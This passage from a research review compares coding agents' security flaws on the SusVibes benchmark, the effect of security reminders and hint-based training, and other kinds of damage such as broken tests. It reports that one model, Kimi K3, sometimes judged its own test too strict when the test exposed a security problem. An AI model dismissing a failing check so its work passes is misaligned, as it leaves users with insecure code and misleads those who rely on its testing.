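| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1%, 87.6% | 24.7%, 46.2% | 72%, 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1%, 87.6% | 21.3%, 38.2% | 76%, 56% |
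| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3%, 91.8% | 22.0%, 37.6% | 75%, 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6%, 70.4% | 18.0%, 19.1% | 76%, 73% |

Every SusVibes request already ended with a general security reminder, so Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of adding a hint to that reminder, while Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the reminder itself. The newer models may also be better at acting on such requests. The results suggest that asking for security helps a good deal, that naming the weakness adds little for an older model, and that the code need not work less well.

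For three of the four models, then, many of the holes weren't due to a lack of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol left a hole in 64% of all tasks without the reminder and 41% with it, so that one sentence removed about a third of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved, which suggests that it lacked the ability. Security experts reviewed 20 failed attempts per model and found that DeepSeek had the largest gaps in basic defensive programming, which fits this reading. They traced the other models' failures to different causes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, which is a clear case of inheritance. Kimi K3 treated the written instructions as complete, and when its own tests exposed a security problem, it sometimes decided that the test was too strict.

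The experiment by Sun and colleagues showed that a model can write a flaw that it would recognise in a review. So not every kind of remaining hole supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models lack knowledge of secure coding even when reminded.

Results vary widely by type of security weakness. With the reminder, the three models that improved wrote working and secure code for about half of the tasks on memory safety, file paths (which include the "notes.txt" hole) and the unpacking of stored data. They hardly improved on exposure of private information or on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an address the attacker chooses. To prevent these two, the agent has to know which data a page may reveal or which addresses the server may contact, and the instructions don't specify either. The failures could therefore come from the models' limited ability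 or from the missing requirement. Tests with tasks that state the policy would distinguish between these explanations.

Training can teach a model to do without a hint some of what it does with one. Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen 3.5 35B on examples of secure coding, planning and testing from stronger models. In one version, they then gave a copy of the model a hint about the danger in each task and trained the model to match the copy's output without seeing the hint. They tested the result on 78 SusVibes tasks, some of which involved types of weakness that had not appeared in training. Working solutions rose from 20.5% before training to 30.8% after the examples and 38.5% after the training with hints. Solutions that were both working and secure rose from 7.7% to 12.8% and then 19.2%, which is only 6, 10 and 15 tasks. Still, function and security improved together, so making code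 more secure doesn't have to reduce the share of working solutions, as hints did in SusVibes.

### How the kinds of damage compare

| Kind of damage | In stronger or newer models | When users ask for better |
|---|---|---|
| Security holes | Still in about three-quarters of working code on dangerous tasks | Fewer in capable models, with large differences by type |
| Unneeded edits to short functions | Usually smaller | Smaller by a third, with more tests passed |
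| Unneeded code in repositories | No less, and perhaps more | Little change |
| Broken existing tests | Less common | Little change in one small model |
| Code that maintainers reject | No clear trend | Not tested |

Broken tests fit the weakness view best. In *TensorBench*, they became less common from one Codex version to the next. When Alonso and colleagues gave a small model a list of related tests, the number of its patches that caused a regression barely fell. To keep distant code working, an agent has to find and understand that code, and asking it to be careful doesn't give it that skill.

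Explicit instructions reduce security holes and oversized repairs more, so habit or an unstated requirement must explain much of that damage. An unstated requirement explains large edits better than it explains most security holes. METR found only weak evidence of any trend over time in code that maintainers reject, and it didn't try different prompts.

None of these experiments can show whether a habit came from the reward or from human code, because the model would improve when asked in either case. Researchers could find out by testing one model before and after RL, each time with and without the security reminder. Suppose that before RL, 50% of its working solutions are insecure without the reminder and 30% with it. If the figures after RL are 70% and 30%, the model has kept its skill but become less likely to use it unasked, and RL caused the change. If they are still 50% and 30%, the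 habit was there before RL.
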